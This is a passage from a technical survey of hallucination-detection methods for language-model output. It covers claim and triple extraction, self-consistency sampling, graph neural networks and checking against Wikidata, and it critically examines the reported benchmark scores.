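Because GraphEval identifies which triples failed the check, a second program, such as Sansford and colleagues' GraphCorrect, can try to repair them without rewriting the rest of the output. For each failed triple, a language model receives the triple and the source and writes a corrected triple. In a separate call, the model receives the original output, the failed triple and the corrected one, and replaces the old information with the new.

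For the song sentence, the model would first change the triple (I Ran (So Far Away), year of first performance, 1983) to match the reference, then replace only the year in the sentence. The model never receives the source and the full output together. Sansford and colleagues argue that this separation keeps the model from adding material from the source or dropping correct parts of the output.

The GraphEval paper reports that GraphCorrect fixed most of the hallucinations that GraphEval found, but it had no human labels for the corrected texts and used hallucination detectors to judge them. A correction that passes a detector may still be wrong, particularly if the detector had flagged a triple by mistake and the model then changed a true statement.

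### Turning the source into triples as well

GraphEval compares triples with ordinary text. *FactAlign* (Rashad, Zahran and colleagues, 2024) instead uses *graph alignment*, matching triples in a graph of the output with their counterparts in a graph of the source. This lets a checker tell intrinsic hallucinations from extrinsic ones. An output triple whose source counterpart has a different value, such as another year, suggests an intrinsic hallucination, while a triple with no counterpart suggests an extrinsic one.

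Rashad and colleagues report an F1 of 0.889 for detecting hallucinations in the GPT-3 biographies and 0.825 for distinguishing intrinsic from extrinsic ones in news summaries. They trained no model for this and needed only one answer per prompt. If the detection score was calculated over sentences, a checker that flagged every sentence would score 0.84, because most of them contain an error.

GraphEval+ also extracts triples from both texts. For each triple in the output, it finds the source triples with the most similar meaning and gives the verifier only those. Agrawal wanted to avoid comparing every triple with a long source, because entailment models handle long texts badly. But balanced accuracy fell to 53.0%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Agrawal suggests that one cause was that GraphEval+ counted a hallucination whenever the language model failed to extract triples.

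In this design, the extractor can also miss or change a fact in the source, which leaves a true triple in the output with nothing to match. A two-graph method can therefore lose information from either text, while GraphEval can lose it only from the output. FactAlign's results suggest that the method can still work despite such losses, but nobody has tested FactAlign and GraphEval+ on the same data.

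### Copying claims word for word

An extractor can also hide an error by correcting it. If the sentence about the band dates "I Ran (So Far Away)" to 1983, a model might extract the claim with the correct year, 1982, from its training data. The verifier would then approve a claim that isn't in the sentence.

In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) try to keep the extractor from correcting errors in a checker called HallDetect. They instruct it to copy claims exactly, without rephrasing them, even if the claims seem implausible or contradict one another. This is stricter than the instruction in RefChecker's prompt, because a triple always needs some rewording. They don't compare their prompt with one that allows rephrasing, so it remains unclear how often extractors correct errors and how much copying helps.

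HallDetect's prompt requests exact copies but also standalone sentences, and these requirements conflict when a sentence like "She opposed the expansion" needs its pronoun replaced. Oukelmoun and colleagues identify unresolved pronouns as the system's main bottleneck because they can lead the verifier to report a contradiction where there is none. HallDetect also extracts at most ten claims per answer, which may be enough for a short summary but would leave most of a biography with 35 facts unchecked.

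### Evidence scattered through a long source

HallDetect's verifier is an entailment model with 435 million parameters, so it faces the same problem with long references as RefChecker's small verifiers. HallDetect divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 roughly equal groups of sentences, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks. For a claim $c$, it finds the chunk $k$ that supports the claim most strongly and, separately, the chunk that contradicts it most strongly. The claim's score is the difference between the two probabilities:

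$$s(c) = \max_{k} P(\text{entailment} \mid k, c) - \max_{k} P(\text{contradiction} \mid k, c).$$

Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with an invented news story in which a mayor praises a plan to extend a light-rail line and a council member votes against it. A summary claims that the mayor opposed the plan. With made-up but realistic probabilities, the highest probability of support from any chunk is 0.18, and the sentence about the mayor has a 0.86 probability of contradicting the claim, so the score is 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68.

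HallDetect flags the answer if any claim scores zero or less. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the $n$ scores, which is the $n$th root of their product, subtracts it from 1 and flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5. One low score reduces a geometric mean more than it would an ordinary average, but in a long answer it may still not be enough to trigger a flag. For example, if a claim that the source never mentions scores 0.05 and the answer's three other claims each score 0.9, the result is 0.56 and HallDetect flags the answer. With nine other claims at 0.9, the result is 0.33 and the answer passes.

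Oukelmoun and colleagues ran HallDetect with three small extractors, each compressed to run on a consumer graphics card, and compared it with the same entailment model given the whole source and the whole answer. The table shows F1 scores for detecting answers that contain a hallucination.

| Texts | Whole answer | HallDetect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News summaries (QAGS-CNN/DM) | 0.64 | 0.73–0.77 |
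| Deliberately altered summaries (FalseSum) | 0.47 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Summaries of dialogue (TofuEval) | 0.29 | 0.33–0.36 |
| Biomedical answers (PubMedQA) | 0.43 | 0.46–0.67 |

On the news summaries, reading the whole answer gave a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.52. HallDetect raised recall to between 0.96 and 1.00, but precision fell to between 0.58 and 0.64. Sansford and colleagues count errors in about 52% of these summaries, so flagging every summary would give an F1 of about 0.68. HallDetect's F1 is only slightly higher. On the dialogues, nearly four in five of its flags were false alarms.

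Some of the gain could come from the scoring rule. A system that flags an answer when any claim fails will flag more answers than one that judges the whole answer once at the same threshold of 0.5. Lowering the whole-answer verifier's threshold would also raise its recall, but Oukelmoun and colleagues haven't tested this. The same could be true of GraphEval, which flags a text when any triple passes 0.5. HallDetect also differs from its baseline in both splitting the answer and dividing the source, and Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects.

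Sometimes no single chunk contains all the evidence for a claim, so RT4CHART, the system from *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), checks the chunks first and then the whole source. The paper gives the example of a company's rules for free trials. Separate sentences state that only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension, that only new users with a verified identity are eligible, and that eligible users may request one extension of seven days. A chatbot's answer that verified new users can extend the free trial once by seven days is correct, but all three sentences are needed to show it.

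In the first pass, RT4CHART compares the claim with overlapping chunks of the source, normally 25 sentences each. A contradiction in any chunk outweighs support in another, the opposite of RefChecker's rule for passages. In the second pass, the verifier reads the whole source and can overturn the first verdict. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the verifier receives that chunk as a hint about where to look, but it has to find the evidence again. If no chunk did either, it searches without a hint. When chunks are only two sentences long, the first pass finds no chunk with enough evidence on the free-trial claim, but the second pass accepts the claim.

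Yu and colleagues tested RT4CHART on RAGTruth++, a set of 408 answers and summaries that models had written from supplied texts, using GPT-4o mini as both extractor and verifier. It reached an F1 of 0.776 for whole answers. The best competing method, a version of HHEM that read each answer in one piece, reached 0.424. It missed 73% of the answers with hallucinations, though every answer it flagged did contain one. RT4CHART's F1 was lower without the second pass, at 0.740. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, its F1 was 0.845 with or without the second pass.

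The choice of model mattered more. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 raised F1 to 0.887 on the small set but lowered it to 0.795 on the large one, because GLM-4.7 flagged too many correct answers. RT4CHART can also miss a change in certainty, for example when a source describes something as possible and the answer presents it as fact.

### Finding the wrong words

RAGTruth++ marks the exact words that the source doesn't support, so Yu and colleagues could directly measure how well a method locates errors. They compared RT4CHART with a single prompt that had GPT-4o mini read the source and the answer and list the unsupported passages. The single prompt did nearly as well at judging whole answers, with an F1 of 0.727 compared with 0.776 for RT4CHART. But it scored only 0.081 for overlap with the words marked in RAGTruth++, compared with 0.404 for RT4CHART. A model that reads the whole answer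 at once can therefore often tell that something is wrong but fail to mark where. Part of the gap may be because the model has trouble quoting passages exactly. The single prompt also doesn't use chunks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extracting claims.

Even when a checker works on claims, it often marks too much text. RT4CHART traces a failed claim back to its place in the answer, often an entire sentence, so it also marks correct words. On the large set, 40% of the text it marked was unsupported, and it found 59% of all unsupported text. For LettuceDetect, a model trained to label individual tokens, those figures were 73% and 29%. The F1 scores were 0.475 for RT4CHART and 0.419 for LettuceDetect.

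These figures also depend on how thoroughly people marked the errors. RAGTruth's original annotators marked 86 unsupported passages in the 408 answers, while the RAGTruth++ annotators marked 865. Under the old labels, a checker would have lost precision for flagging real errors that the original annotators missed. To label the larger set, Yu and colleagues had a language model flag answers where it disagreed with the original annotation, and two of them reviewed the 1,546 flagged cases. Any error that both the original annotators and the language model missed would remain unmarked, which may slightly favour checkers built on similar models.

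## How can facts be checked by asking the model again?

When no reference is available, a checker can compare an answer with other answers from the same model. SelfCheckGPT, the sentence-level method from Manakul and colleagues, does this on the reasoning that facts a model learned well will recur each time it answers, while invented claims will vary. A model asked to complete "Lionel Messi is a" will almost always produce "footballer", because its training data probably mention him often. For "John Smith is a", no profession is clearly the most likely, so each new answer may give a different one.

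The comparison measures whether a model is consistent, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it has learned the wrong year for a song, most new answers will repeat that year and the checker will accept it. Conversely, a true detail will look invented if the model leaves it out of most answers.

### Comparing sentences with samples

SelfCheckGPT checks an answer by having the model respond to the same prompt 20 more times, with enough randomness for the responses to differ. The best of its five versions then asks a language model, for one sample at a time, whether the sample supports a given sentence of the original answer. "No" counts as 1, "yes" as 0 and any other reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over all samples. If 17 samples fail to support a sentence and three support it, the score is 0.85, which suggests a hallucination. Other versions use an entailment model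 for the comparison or look for the sentence's rarest word in the samples.

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues created the GPT-3 biographies that many later papers reuse, usually under the name WikiBio. To avoid very obscure subjects, they drew 238 at random from the longest fifth of a set of Wikipedia articles, then had GPT-3 write an article about each. Annotators judged 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences entirely hallucinated, 33.1% partly false and 27.0% accurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (similar to Fleiss's), was 0.60 for the three labels and 0.75 with the two false labels combined.

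Manakul and colleagues also gave the prompt version the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples. Comparing the two shows how much worse a checker does without a reference.

| Task on WikiBio | Random guessing | 20 samples | Wikipedia paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find false sentences (AUC-PR) | 72.96 | 93.42 | 93.59 |
| Find accurate sentences (AUC-PR) | 27.04 | 67.09 | 73.11 |
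| Find entirely hallucinated sentences, leaving out wholly invented articles (AUC-PR) | 29.72 | 53.19 | 65.26 |
| Match human scores for whole articles (Pearson) | – | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The samples do as well as the paragraph on the first task, where nearly three-quarters of the sentences are false, but fall 12 points behind on the third. Some of that gap may come from errors that GPT-3 repeats, though the experiment doesn't separate these from other causes.

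### From sentences to facts

FactSelfCheck, which Sawczyn and colleagues released in 2025 and published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, scores triples instead of sentences.

FactSelfCheck first has a language model (Llama 3.1 70B in the experiments) list the entities in the answer, then the types of relation between them. The model then goes through the answer sentence by sentence and writes triples using both lists, with the full answer as context. It sometimes uses entities or relations that weren't on the lists, so FactSelfCheck adds them. The model receives the expanded lists when it extracts triples from the samples. Without them, it might write "first performed in" for the answer and "debut year" for a sample, and the checker would have to recognize that the two mean the same.

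FactSelfCheck has three ways to score a fact. The simplest counts how many sample graphs contain it. For a fact $f$ and a set of samples $S$, each with a graph $KG_s$, the score is

$$H(f) = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{I}[f \in KG_s].$$

If 14 of 20 sample graphs contain the triple (I Ran (So Far Away), year of first performance, 1983), its score is 1 − 14/20 = 0.3. The triple is false, but its score is low because the same mistake appears in 14 of the samples. The formula also requires an exact match, so a sample graph that gives the year as "early 1983" wouldn't count as a match.

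The other two scores allow for different wording. One uses a language model to check whether a sample's graph supports the fact. The other, FactSelfCheck-Text, uses the model to check the fact against the sample's text, so it doesn't require extracting graphs from the samples. Both scores are the share of samples for which the model answers "no". FactSelfCheck-Text is therefore close to SelfCheckGPT's prompt version, with a triple in place of the sentence.

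One of GPT-3's biographies is about the Bosnian footballer Kenan Hasagić. SelfCheckGPT gives its opening sentence a score of 1.0, the worst possible. Sawczyn and colleagues list these scores for the facts in it:

| Fact in the sentence | Score | Wikipedia biography |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Born 28 April 1988 | 1.00 | Born 1 February 1980 |
| Bosnian | 0.00 | Bosnian |
| Professional footballer | 0.20 | Footballer |
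| Midfielder | 0.55 | Goalkeeper |
| Plays in the Bosnian Premier League | 0.45 | Plays for Balıkesirspor, a Turkish club |
| Plays for Željezničar | 0.85 | Plays for Balıkesirspor |

With a threshold of 0.3, FactSelfCheck sorts all six correctly. But a score of 0.55 means about nine of the 20 samples supported the claim that he is a midfielder. If five more had supported it, the score would have dropped to 0.3.

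At this threshold, FactSelfCheck missed 175 false facts over the whole dataset, so at least about 70% of the samples must have supported each of them. Some may be true, since GPT-4o could have labeled a fact false just because the Wikipedia biography leaves it out. FactSelfCheck also wrongly flagged 832 true facts, some probably because most samples left them out, though Sawczyn and colleagues don't measure how many.

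### Two unfair comparisons

Besides WikiBio, Sawczyn and colleagues tested sentence scores on FavaMultiSamples. To build this dataset, they took 460 answers that ChatGPT and Llama 2 had written to varied questions and that other researchers had already annotated, then generated 20 samples for each answer. The original version of ChatGPT was no longer available, so they used a later one. The samples for ChatGPT's answers therefore show what a different version tends to say, which weakens the premise of the method.

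The table gives AUC-PR for finding false sentences or facts. A sentence's FactSelfCheck score is the highest score of any fact in it.

| Method | WikiBio sentences | FavaMultiSamples sentences | WikiBio facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | 93.60 | 46.91 | 86.18 |
| FactSelfCheck, sample texts | 92.45 | 42.80 | 93.41 |
| FactSelfCheck, model reads sample graphs | 91.82 | 40.63 | 92.25 |
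| FactSelfCheck, frequency | 88.48 | 48.52 | 87.99 |
| Random scores | 72.96 | 21.70 | 65.79 |

Comparing sentence scores puts FactSelfCheck at a disadvantage because it has to combine several fact scores into one, and a single true fact with a high score can make an accurate sentence look false. It also gives a sentence a score of 0.5 when the extractor finds no facts in it, which happened for 1% of sentences on WikiBio and 6% on FavaMultiSamples.

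Comparing fact scores disadvantages SelfCheckGPT, which scores only whole sentences. FactSelfCheck-Text uses nearly the same question as SelfCheckGPT, so its 7-point lead on the 5,488 facts mostly shows the benefit of checking each fact separately. FactSelfCheck also extracted these facts, so the test doesn't penalise it for any it missed.

FactSelfCheck's win on FavaMultiSamples is less convincing than it looks. Of its three versions, the frequency version did best there but worst on WikiBio, so anyone choosing a version by its WikiBio results would have used FactSelfCheck-Text and lost to SelfCheckGPT by 4 points. The frequency version's 48.52 may also be partly an artefact of tied scores. A fact that appears in no sample graph scores 1, and so does its sentence, which probably leaves many sentences tied for the top score. Sawczyn and colleagues note that AUC-PR can be high for a checker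 that gives everything the same score. Such a checker would score about 61 on this dataset under one common way of calculating the area. When the task was to find accurate sentences instead, the frequency version scored 80.21, barely above the 78.30 expected from guessing, while SelfCheckGPT scored 88.39.

As samples were added, scores on WikiBio rose quickly up to five samples and slowly after that, while AUC-PR for finding false sentences on FavaMultiSamples fell. Sawczyn and colleagues suggest that with few samples, the methods treat normal variation as hallucination, and that detection may have improved despite the lower AUC-PR. Ties could also be part of the explanation, since few samples allow only a few different scores.

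### Does a list of false facts help a model correct itself?

Sawczyn and colleagues also had GPT-4o correct the WikiBio biographies. GPT-4o received the original prompt and GPT-3's text, and could change each sentence, leave it unchanged or decline to correct it. One condition provided nothing else, the second added a list of the sentences that SelfCheckGPT had flagged, and the third added a list of the facts that FactSelfCheck-Text had flagged. GPT-4o had no reference text, so any correction had to come from its own memory. It then judged the corrected sentences against the Wikipedia biographies.

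| What GPT-4o received | Factual | Not factual | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No list | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| List of flagged sentences | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| List of flagged facts | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

Sawczyn and colleagues report gains of 35.5% for facts and 10.6% for sentences, relative to the first row. In absolute terms, the factual share rose by about 8 and 2 percentage points. The list of facts helped more, even though about a fifth of the facts that FactSelfCheck-Text flags at this threshold are true by GPT-4o's own labels. But 64% of the sentences were still wrong, and telling a model that a date of birth is false doesn't help much if it doesn't know the right one.

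The size of the gain is uncertain. WikiBio has no separate part for tuning, so Sawczyn and colleagues used the thresholds for both lists that gave the highest F1 on the dataset itself. Those thresholds might work less well on other text. GPT-4o both corrected the texts and judged the results, with no human check. To support the judge's reliability, Sawczyn and colleagues cite other studies, including one of their own, which found that such judges agree well with people. GPT-4o may have been stricter than the human annotators, who rated 27% of GPT-3's original sentences accurate. It accepted only 23% even after it had tried to correct them without a list. The ranking of the three conditions would still hold if GPT-4o was equally strict in all of them.

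### Comparing each fact with its neighbours

FactSelfCheck judges every triple separately, so it can miss an error in how two facts relate. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that says Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the theory of relativity. An extractor may turn this into one triple about the theory and another about the prize. Both triples are true, but the sentence is false because he won the prize for other work.

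GCA extracts triples from the answer and ten samples and builds a graph for each text. Every entity starts with an embedding. A *graph neural network* then mixes each entity's embedding with those of its neighbours, using different weights for different relations. Afterwards, the embedding of "Nobel Prize" also reflects the text's other claims about Einstein.

To compare an answer's triple with a sample, GCA looks for triples in the sample with the same subject and a similar relation. The answer's triple gains a point if the objects are also similar. It loses a point if a similar object appears in a sample triple with a different subject or a dissimilar relation. These points add up to a consistency score $C$.

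A true fact that the samples omit gains no points, so GCA also asks the model new questions about each triple. The model has to name the subject from a description, fill in a missing relation, and pick the true triple from a list in which the others have different objects. For the triple (Paris, possession, long history), a question might ask which city has a long history, the Eiffel Tower and is the capital of France. The extra details come from other triples that have passed an initial check, and they narrow down the possible answers. The shares of successful replies, $S_h$, $S_r$ and $S_t$, go into a weighted sum with the consistency score:

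$$F = w_1 S_h + w_2 S_r + w_3 S_t + w_4 C.$$

Fang and colleagues report that GCA had higher F1 and accuracy than six other methods on three datasets. On WikiBio, GCA judged whole articles with an F1 of 90.7 and an accuracy of 83.2%. However, only 12 of the 238 articles are free of errors, so flagging them all would give an F1 of 97.4 and an accuracy of 95%. Fang and colleagues recognise this imbalance and also tested GCA on those 12 articles plus 48 with errors, where its F1 was 90.5, compared with 88.9 for flagging everything.

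The new questions contributed more than the graphs on PHD, a set of 300 articles by ChatGPT. Removing the questions lowered F1 from 55.4 to 38.1, while removing the graph comparison lowered it only to 54.0. Fang and colleagues also collected texts with the Einstein type of error, and GCA flagged 86% of them, compared with 68% for the next-best method. The published scores imply that every text in this set has an error, so the test can't measure how often GCA flags correct texts. It's also unclear how the graph would catch the error in the example, because a correct text that mentions the theory and the prize separately could produce the same two triples and therefore the same graph.

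Sawczyn and colleagues declined to compare FactSelfCheck with GCA because Fang and colleagues had tuned six of GCA's parameters on WikiBio, the same data they used for evaluation. A method with more adjustable parameters can fit the peculiarities of a test set more closely, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new text. Fang and colleagues also chose thresholds for several competing methods on WikiBio, but most of those methods have fewer parameters to adjust. FactSelfCheck's AUC-PR scores avoid this problem because they need no threshold, but its correction experiment does not avoid it.

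### Linking facts that are far apart

*Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds qualifiers to the triples. Its method, HRKG-HD, could record Einstein's prize as (Einstein, received, Nobel Prize) with the qualifier "reason: theory of relativity", which keeps the false link between the prize and relativity in the fact.

HRKG-HD also makes each fact a node, linked to its subject, its object and the values of its qualifiers. For example, a shared date would connect the fact that a band released a single in March 1982 with the fact that its singer moved to London that month, even if the two appear five paragraphs apart. A graph neural network passes information along these links, so a fact's representation can reflect other facts several steps away.

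For a fact in the answer, HRKG-HD looks for one in the samples with the same subject, a similar relation and at least one qualifier of the same kind. It then adds the similarity of the two objects, $o$ and $o'$, to the average similarity of the shared qualifiers' values:

$$C = S(o, o') + \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(v, v') \in V} S(v, v').$$

Here $V$ is the set of paired values. The embeddings of "1982" and "1983" may be very similar, so a wrong year might lower a fact's score only slightly. If a fact has no counterpart in the samples, HRKG-HD queries the model about it, as GCA does. It flags a sentence whose facts score too low, and flags a text that contains any flagged sentence.

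Li and colleagues also built a benchmark, LHD, because they considered existing ones too short and their facts too loosely connected. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write dense encyclopaedia-style texts about 300 subjects, from obscure to well known. The texts averaged 644 tokens, with five samples for each. Three annotators labelled the sentences, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.75. They judged 91% of the sentences false overall, and 85% for the best-known subjects. The prompt asked for many interconnected facts, which may partly explain these rates.

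HRKG-HD beat GCA and most other methods in nearly every test. But in some tests, the label "false" is so common that flagging everything would have scored better. The table shows accuracy, and the GCA results come from a rerun by Li and colleagues.

| Test | GCA | HRKG-HD | Flagging everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiBio, whole articles | 75.3% | 80.7% | 95% |
| WikiBio, sentences | 76.3% | 86.0% | 73% |
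| LHD, sentences | 68.3% | 74.3% | 91% |

HRKG-HD does clearly better than this trivial rule only on WikiBio sentences. Even there, Li and colleagues chose the threshold that scored best on the test data, as they did for the other methods. GCA's accuracy on WikiBio articles was also 8 points lower in their tests than in the original paper, so these scores depend heavily on the setup.

The best evidence that linking distant facts helps comes from grouping hallucinations by how many steps separate them from the relevant supporting facts. At three steps or more, HRKG-HD had an F1 of 77.5, compared with 67.2 for GCA. The gap was about 1 point at one or two steps, and the two methods were equal at zero steps. This pattern is expected if the links help, although Li and colleagues measured the distances in HRKG-HD's own graphs.

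Removing the qualifiers lowered F1 on LHD sentences from 72.4 to 58.2, which suggests they matter a great deal. Replacing the network's relation-specific attention with ordinary attention lowered it further, to 51.5. That result is hard to explain because Li and colleagues never trained the network, so its weights for different relations can't have been learned from data.

They also left out the strongest competitors. The only version of SelfCheckGPT they tested measures how similar sentences are. In Manakul and colleagues' experiments, that version scored 81.96 on WikiBio sentences, compared with 93.42 for the prompt version. Because they tested neither the prompt version nor FactSelfCheck, it remains open whether linking facts works better than asking about each one separately.

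## How are triples checked against a knowledge graph such as Wikidata?

An outside reference can expose mistakes that asking the model again would miss because the model makes them every time. A knowledge graph is a convenient reference because its contents are already triples. Common choices are Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, and DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia's articles.

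Some "knowledge-graph-based" checkers look up the triples from a model's output in an existing graph such as Wikidata. They have to match the output's wording to the graph's entries and decide how to interpret missing entries. The term also covers GraphEval and FactAlign, which turn the output into a graph and compare it with a supplied text.

### One triple, step by step

Suppose a model writes that Einstein was born in Munich, and the extractor returns (Einstein, born in, Munich). Einstein was born in Ulm, and his family moved to Munich when he was a small child.

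Wikidata gives every entity a numbered identifier, and likewise every relation, which it calls a *property*. The checker first finds the identifiers for the names (*entity linking*), then the one for the relation (*relation mapping*). Here it should choose Q937 for Albert Einstein and P19 for "place of birth". It then sends a query in SPARQL, a standard language for querying such graphs:

`SELECT ?place WHERE { wd:Q937 wdt:P19 ?place }`

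The query returns Ulm. A person has only one place of birth, so the checker should reject the triple. Each step can go wrong, though:

| Step | Possible error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity linking | The checker picks Alfred Einstein, a musicologist who was born in Munich. | It accepts the false triple. |
| Relation mapping | It picks "residence" instead of "place of birth". | It may accept the triple, because Albert Einstein did live in Munich. |
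| Query | It searches Munich's entry for people born there, but Wikidata records birthplaces in the entries on people. | It finds nothing. |
| Interpretation | It treats any value other than "Ulm" as false. | It rejects Munich, but would also reject "Germany", which is true. |

In *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), most failed checks came from linking names to entities, since one name can have hundreds of candidates. Once the checker had found the right entity, facts generated by a language model matched Wikidata more than 95% of the time. *Wikontic* (2025), a system that builds graphs in Wikidata's format, compares each new name with the ten closest existing entries. It prompts a language model with these entries and their types to decide whether the name means the same as one of them. This can merge "Nolan" with "Christopher Nolan". Types wouldn't distinguish Albert Einstein from Alfred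 Einstein, since both are people, but short descriptions would.

Some relations have no matching property in Wikidata. It has none for admiration, so a checker given (Einstein, admired, Mozart) might use "influenced by", which means something else. Even two established graphs don't have equivalents for all of each other's terms. *Automating SPARQL Query Translations between DBpedia and Wikidata* (2025) looked for Wikidata equivalents of 637 DBpedia terms, both entities and relations, and found none for 144. *DARE* (2026) retrieves every triple attached to the entities in a claim, then keeps those whose relations are relevant to the claim, so it doesn't have to pick one property in advance.

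### A missing value and a different value

A triple missing from a graph may be false, or nobody may have added it. Treating missing triples as false is called the *closed-world assumption*, and treating them as unknown is called the *open-world assumption*. Wikidata is incomplete, so a checker that uses it needs the open-world assumption, except for relations that can have only one value.

Let $O$ be the set of values that the graph gives for a subject and a property. For a triple with the object $o$, a careful checker would follow a rule like this:

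$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{supported} & \text{if } o \in O, \\ \text{refuted} & \text{if } o \notin O,\ O \neq \emptyset \text{ and the property is single-valued}, \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For Einstein's place of birth, $O$ contains only Ulm, so the rule refutes Munich. If the graph had no birthplace for him, the verdict would be "unknown".

The rule returns "unknown" for (Albert Einstein, occupation, patent examiner) if the graph lists only "physicist" and "university teacher" as his occupations. The claimed value is again missing and the graph has other values, but people can have several occupations, so these don't rule out the claimed one. "Refuted" would be wrong, because Einstein did work as a patent examiner in Bern.

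The rule still requires checking that two different values conflict. For example, "Ulm" and "Germany" are compatible as places because Ulm is in Germany. Some properties, such as a company's headquarters, have a single value only at a given time, so the checker also needs dates for them.

A more permissive approach is to assume *local completeness*, meaning that if a graph has any value for a subject and property, it has all of them. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026), methods that judge facts by the graph alone rely on this assumption when they treat missing links as negative evidence. The assumption is reasonable for birthplaces, but a checker using it would reject the claim that Einstein worked at the patent office if the graph listed only his other employers.

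Some test sets rely on the closed-world assumption. *SWORD* (2026), which tests whether language models reject factual errors in eight languages, creates false triples by replacing the subject or object of a Wikidata triple. If the new triple is also in Wikidata, it draws another. It labels any new triple missing from Wikidata "false", even if the triple is true.

### Gaps and old values

How often a checker must answer "unknown" depends heavily on the property. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) examined the Wikidata entries for 4,325 people who had spoken in the German parliament. About 98–100% of them had basic facts such as date of birth, occupation and party, but only about 24% had a value for "educated at". A checker could therefore test a claim about almost any of these politicians' birth dates, but would usually have to answer "unknown" to a claim about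 where they studied.

Wikidata is also missing whole entities. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) extracted a knowledge graph from a language model, searched the web for the entities that Wikidata lacked, and found that the large majority were real. Failing to find an entity in Wikidata is therefore poor evidence that a model invented it.

*SQuIREL* (2026) describes Recoin, a tool that compares an entry with similar entries and lists the properties it probably lacks. Recoin is meant to measure completeness, but a checker could use this list to tell an ordinary gap from a suspicious one.

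Outdated values are more dangerous than gaps because they can make a checker reject a true claim. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) audited test questions drawn from Wikidata and found that about 75% of those on company headquarters had outdated answers. For example, Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. A checker that assumes each company has only one headquarters would reject San Jose. The audit covered obscure facts, so 75% is not an estimate for Wikidata as a whole.

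The same audit found a more systematic error in entries for sculptures, where the "creator" property often listed the foundry that cast the bronze instead of the sculptor. The entry for Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I* listed Susse Frères, so a checker could reject the true claim that Giacometti made it.

A curated graph works best as a reference for short facts about well-covered subjects, such as birth dates, birthplaces and political offices. The query returns the value directly, so the checker doesn't have to find it in a passage or decide which of two people the passage is about. Text is better for reasons, opinions and recent changes, many of which have no property in the graph or haven't been added yet. *FactNet* (2026) points out that Wikidata supplies no textual evidence, so a reader who doubts a value has no passage that explains it and would help them judge it for themselves.

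### KEA Explain

*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares two whole graphs instead of looking up triples one at a time. A language model first turns the output into a graph. An entity linker then finds the matching Wikidata entries, and SPARQL queries retrieve the triples that connect them. If a text mentions only Einstein and Munich, the query wouldn't return Ulm, Einstein's birthplace. KEA Explain also converts the entities' Wikidata and Wikipedia descriptions into triples, which may supply the missing birthplace.

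For each triple in the output, KEA Explain keeps the reference triple with the closest meaning. It also groups similar labels, so that "capital of France" and "Paris" count as the same. Then it applies the *Weisfeiler-Lehman graph kernel*, a measure of how similar two graphs are. Every node starts with its own label. In each of five rounds, the node gets a new label that combines its current one with those of its neighbours. The kernel counts how often each label occurs in each graph, including the starting labels, and scores the overlap from 0 to 1.

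For example, one graph might link Einstein to Munich and another might link him to Ulm. Each graph has two nodes and six sets of labels, so it has 12 labels. If the grouping step keeps the two cities apart, the graphs share only the starting label "Albert Einstein". From the first round on, Einstein's labels also differ because they include different cities. The score is 1/12, or about 0.08, which is below the threshold of 0.3 that Haskins and Adams used with Wikidata.

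A gap in Wikidata can have much the same effect. If the graph lacks a true fact, KEA Explain pairs the claim with the closest triple it can find, which may be about something else, and the similarity falls. Haskins and Adams tested the Wikidata version on the GPT-3 biographies:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KEA Explain | 0.734 | 0.984 | 0.841 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.843 | 0.917 | 0.879 |
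| AlignScore | 0.809 | 0.981 | 0.886 |
| Flagging every sentence | 0.730 | 1.000 | 0.844 |

KEA Explain's F1 was slightly lower than it would have been if it had flagged every sentence. Its balanced accuracy was 0.523, barely better than guessing, because it cleared only about 6% of the accurate sentences. Haskins and Adams suspect that it often failed to retrieve obscure entities from Wikidata. It did better with supplied documents, reaching a balanced accuracy of 0.761 on SummEval, though they chose the threshold that worked best on that data.

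To explain a flag, KEA Explain looks for pairs of triples that agree in two places and differ in the third, such as (France, capital city, Paris) and (France, capital, Rome). It works out which links to add and remove, and a language model writes the explanation. This works well for capitals, but the test doesn't check whether a relation can have several values, so it could present "physicist" as a correction of "patent examiner" even when a person was both.

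Haskins and Adams evaluated explanations for only 20 news summaries, using the source articles as the reference. Average ratings out of 5 fell from 4.85 for the least consistent summaries to 3.15 for the most consistent in the sample. Explanations were therefore weakest where the errors were subtle, and the ratings don't cover explanations based on Wikidata.

### Language models as judges of graph facts

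*FactKG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark for checking claims against a knowledge graph. It contains about 108,000 claims based on DBpedia. Some need only one triple, while others need a chain of triples, combine several claims or contain a negation. *Existence* claims state that an entity has some relation, such as a spouse, without naming the other entity. *Fact or Fiction?* (2024) describes the task as labelling every claim true or false, with no "unknown" option.

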